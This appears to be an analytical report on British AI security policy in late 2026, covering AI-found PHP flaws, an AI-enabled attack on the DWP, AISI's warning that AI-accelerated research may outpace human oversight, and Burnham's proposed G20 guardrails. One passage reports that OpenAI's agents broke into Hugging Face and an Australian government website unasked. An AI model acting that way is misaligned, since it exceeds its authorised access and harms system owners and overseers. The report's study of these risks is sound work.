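On 21 October 2026, eight days after McCallum's speech, the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing the code with AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

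### The race to patch PHP

Word of the two PHP flaws leaked early. PHP runs on a website's server, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it may be able to reach whatever the server holds. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

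By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no large-scale attacks. The break-ins prove that somebody had a working attack within five days of the patch, but not that AI wrote it.

Defenders using AI found these flaws before any known attacker did, which was also the aim of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But they still depended on the owners of an enormous number of websites to install the fix. Five quiet days are encouraging but don't prove much, because many small sites go unpatched for months and attackers can target them later.

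### Narayan's warning and the NCSC's "marked rise"

On 3 November Narayan, the AI minister, said at a Bloomberg event in London that a cyber breach was "extremely likely" in both the public and private sectors, and that neither was ready (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*). His view had hardly changed from three weeks earlier, when he called a major attack "likely, if not inevitable".

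He was unlikely to be wrong, because serious breaches were already frequent before Mythos existed. His admission that the government was not ready was more informative.

Narayan pointed to an extra £120 million for AISI in the latest Budget. The money should help ministers learn sooner what attackers might be able to do, but testing AI models does not fix vulnerable systems such as old hospital computers. Hours before Narayan spoke, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had said that British firms were "willfully blind" to threats from Russia, Iran and China.

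Later in November, the NCSC said it was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness, and the NCSC's advice was still to get the basics right.

Burnham later said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, November had more than six times the monthly average for that period. The comparison means little without the totals, because a rise from one attack a month to seven would fit it as well as a rise from 100 to 700. Investigators may also have started looking harder for signs of AI, which could explain some of the increase.

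Experts had said that same month that they had not seen exploitation grow in step with the number of known flaws. Both observations could be right. If hackers who would have attacked anyway start using AI, AI-assisted attacks will rise quickly even if the total number of attacks barely changes.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On Thursday 26 November an attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's highest-spending government department, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. Payments continued, but Martin reported that the government took its online welfare and pensions services down as a precaution.

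The online services were still down on 1 December, and the government had not said when they would return. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reported that at least some were offline a week after the attack.

Some of the affected systems held personal data. The department said there was so far "no evidence of customer data loss". That does not rule out theft, because investigators can need weeks to work out what an intruder copied.

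Government statements about AI's part in the attack varied in confidence. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack. The Prime Minister's Office's written account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), was more cautious, saying that investigations were continuing and that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools. Pat McFadden, now the Work and Pensions Secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI.

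Downing Street's "suggested" is a better guide than "confirming" because it describes an inference from how the intruders behaved. "Confirming" implies proof, and Burnham gave no further facts to support that word.

The government has published no evidence beyond the phrase "speed and nature". It has not described what the attackers did, named a suspect or said which agency judged that they used AI. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since WannaCry, which was ordinary malware, spread around the world within hours in 2017. The "nature" of the attack could be much better evidence, for example if the intruder tried many different approaches at once and rewrote its code after each failure.

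Investigators have published stronger evidence in other cases, such as the malware in Ukraine that sent requests to an AI model during an attack. The British government may have similar evidence and want to keep it from the attackers while the investigation continues.

"AI-enabled" is also broad. It could describe a criminal who used a chatbot to polish a deceptive email, which would be routine by late 2026, or an AI agent that carried out the whole break-in, which might be the kind of fully automated attack that the NCSC had thought unlikely by 2027. Ministers have not said which was closer to what happened.

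Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, though Martin found it unclear how this differed from what normally follows an attack on the government. He also asked the DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments, and the Cabinet Secretary for a rapid review of every department's defences. In January the government had already admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed for years and it could not meet its target of securing all government organisations against known vulnerabilities by 2030.

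The DWP attack also exposed a gap in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill could require a hospital to report an attack within 24 hours, but it did not cover the DWP, which pays the country's pensions. Ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The government planned to publish a separate, repeatedly delayed National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

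### AISI's letter about AI that builds AI

Three days after the attack, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's director and its director of research, warned Burnham about a different danger. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026), they wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham had the letter published the next day.

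The AI Security Institute explained the process in its *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter. AI agents at the companies write and run code, repair the systems that researchers use, and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

This could create a feedback loop in which more capable models do more research, which in turn produces more capable models. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when it happens without human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

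Whether such a loop would speed up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement takes as much work as the last, it will arrive in half the time, and the one after that may come sooner still. But if it takes four times as much work, because researchers have used up the easy ideas, it will take twice as long to arrive. AISI said in the primer that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

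The letter cited evidence from the companies, including two figures quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic had said that AI led 26 per cent of certain work. This is probably the same measure as in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which reported in September that Anthropic said AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development.

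OpenAI's figure shows that the company relies heavily on AI, but it measures the cost of the agents' work, not what they discovered. AI researchers also tend to receive much of their pay in stock, so leaving stock out makes the agents' share look larger.

Anthropic's figure is easier to interpret, at least roughly. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take 74 per cent as long, so progress would be about a third faster. AI probably also speeds up some of the work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger. Even so, Anthropic would still be far from no longer needing its researchers.

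De Zoete and Burnikell's main conclusion, about which they were "highly uncertain", was that if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also quotes them as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to Faisal, they added that nobody knew how to ensure that a model consistently did what its developers intended.

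This last claim is the best supported, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website that year without anyone asking them to. The claim about speed rests more on the companies' own reports, and AISI has less chance to check what happens inside a laboratory than to test a finished model.

They ended with a warning that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might only appear once it was already happening. That may well be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, since a lack of proof would fit both a coming acceleration and none. Regular figures from every major company on how much research AI does and how much faster the research is going would help tell the two apart. AISI's primer covered what evidence would help governments and the public keep track.

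### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham focused on the letter when he gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and should agree on one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", but added that it was not "all doom". Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

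He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Cabinet committees can make decisions and follow them up, so this gave ministers a regular place to discuss what the intelligence chiefs had reportedly told them in October. Nobody has said publicly whether that briefing prompted the committee's creation.

Burnham's larger plan was for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, and it will host the group's leaders that November. Burnham wanted the leaders to agree on four guardrails.

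| Guardrail | What it would require | Britain's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Reliable ways to control and monitor very capable models | AISI had told Burnham that current methods had "significant limitations" |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | A deadline and an official to report to | No legal duty on AI developers |
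| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Access to models and to the companies' records | AISI relied on the companies' goodwill |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | Limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities | No way to recall an open-weight model |

The second and third guardrails are the most practical, because governments already know how to require reports and inspections in other industries. The first depends as much on research as on diplomacy, so leaders could sign it in 2027 and still have no reliable way to comply.

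Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the summit. If the length of cyber tasks that AI could finish alone kept doubling at the rate AISI had estimated in February, it would grow about sixfold in the year before the leaders met. AISI was due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before an earlier G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

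### Metreweli at the Doha Forum

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave a rare public speech at the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar. She told the audience to expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead", according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). As evidence, she said defenders had been racing in recent weeks to patch AI-discovered vulnerabilities before attackers could use them. She advised states, businesses and individuals to follow their national cyber security guidance, as Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reported.

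She said MI6 was also tracking "potentially catastrophic risks", in which AI might help people get chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. Her list largely matches McCallum's in October, with the addition of a threat to the cryptography that protects the world economy. Gulf News reported that the AI industry and the US National Security Agency had given similar warnings that week.

Cryptography protects a bank payment, for example, by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. AI could help an attacker in two ways. It could find a mistake in the scrambling software, which programmers can patch like any other flaw. Or it could find a much faster way to solve the mathematical problem on which the protection depends, which would put every system using the same method at risk at once. Replacing the method would take far longer than a patch. In 2025 the NCSC gave British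 organisations until 2035 to replace encryption that future quantum computers might break. The press reports of Metreweli's speech do not make clear which of the two she meant, or how close she thought either was.

Metreweli said that with "imminent recursive self-improvement" the world needed ways to ensure that "AI capabilities don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them". "Imminent" is much firmer than anything quoted from AISI's letter, which expressed high uncertainty. She said MI6 was "with the labs" and had a "privileged view", so she may have had reasons she could not share. But MI6's main skill is recruiting human sources abroad, and AISI's researchers are better placed to judge how soon AI might improve itself, so their estimate is the safer one.

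She called for collective action. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said, adding that no nation could make the technology safe alone. She urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and keep people involved in key decisions. She also supported Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement. In the same week, King Charles and technology executives had published ten principles for developing AI responsibly. Euronews' *UK spy chief warns of AI risks and calls for collective action* (2026) reported that she described the times as a new era of "unpeace".

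### From misuse to loss of control

The October briefing to the Cabinet was reportedly about the misuse of AI. Most of McCallum's remarks on AI in his speech that month were also about misuse, though he ended by discussing AI as an actor that might be smarter than people. By 30 November the Prime Minister was putting human control of AI first, and five days later the head of MI6 gave it a prominent place in a speech about conflict.

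Officials already knew about the risk of loss of control. McCallum had raised it in 2025, and the measures of 12 October covered AI agents. On 18 November the Commons business committee had written that the most capable models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". The late November warning differed in who gave it and how urgent it was.

Burnham and Metreweli probably based their warnings on AISI's letter rather than reaching the same view independently. Burnham quoted the letter, and Metreweli's sentence about overseeing and controlling AI is very close to one in it. Their warnings therefore add little evidence beyond AISI's original judgement, though they show that the government took it seriously.

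The DWP attack doesn't support that judgement either, although Burnham discussed both on the same day. Ministers described the attack as deliberate and malicious, which makes it an example of misuse. AISI described another connection between the two dangers in its primer. If AI speeds up AI research, abilities that help hackers or makers of biological weapons could arrive before anyone has tested the models or built safeguards for them. So even a government worried only about terrorists and hostile states would have a good reason to watch how fast companies automate their research.

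### What an agreement could do without the United States and China

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control of AI, but that it needed the cooperation of the United States and China. Companies in those two countries build nearly all of the most capable models. If AI began to improve itself, this would probably happen inside one of their laboratories, before any British tester saw the new model.

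Neither country is an easy partner. In September, after the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, Donald Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. By 19 November he had softened a little. He told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, responded to Metreweli's speech by talking mainly about AI's benefits, though he said it needed to be "properly directed". Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to Burnham's plan.

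When Burnham first proposed the plan in September, he said Britain could act as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain can offer AISI's experience of testing both American and Chinese models. But AISI needs the United States for access to models, and British intelligence agencies accuse China of espionage, so China might reasonably doubt that Britain was neutral.

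The US and China may also not need a broker. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that AI came up when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. Those talks might produce the most important agreement, which the G20 could then extend to other countries. Britain seems unlikely to persuade either side if the talks go badly.

The United States and China have already both signed the Bletchley Declaration, at Britain's first AI summit in November 2023, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both were statements of principle, without inspectors or penalties. A Manchester Compact of the same kind would be achievable but would not stop a company determined to go faster. G20 declarations are not legally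 binding either.

A smaller group of countries could still do something useful. In November 2025 the G20 adopted a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States had boycotted the summit. If Britain, the European Union, Japan, India and others made prompt incident reporting a condition of selling AI in their markets, American companies would have a strong reason to comply. The countries could also share test results, so that no country had to negotiate access to every model itself.

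This approach would be much less effective for models that nobody sells. A Chinese company can put an open-weight model online for anyone to download, and an American company can use a model for its own research without offering it to customers. Without help from China and the United States, a compact could therefore improve reporting and testing but do little about AI that improves itself, the danger Burnham stressed most.

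Others objected that Britain was asking the world for rules it had not adopted itself. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Besides AISI's lack of a right to see models, the gaps that the business committee listed included controls on how companies train and use models internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin.

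The government can reply that a strict British law would bind few of the companies that matter and might lead them to delay releasing their models in Britain. That is a fair argument against acting alone on model design, but a weak one against a duty to report incidents, which would place little burden on companies and is already among Burnham's four guardrails. Parliament could make that duty law before the leaders arrive in November 2027, so that Britain would be asking other countries to copy an existing law.
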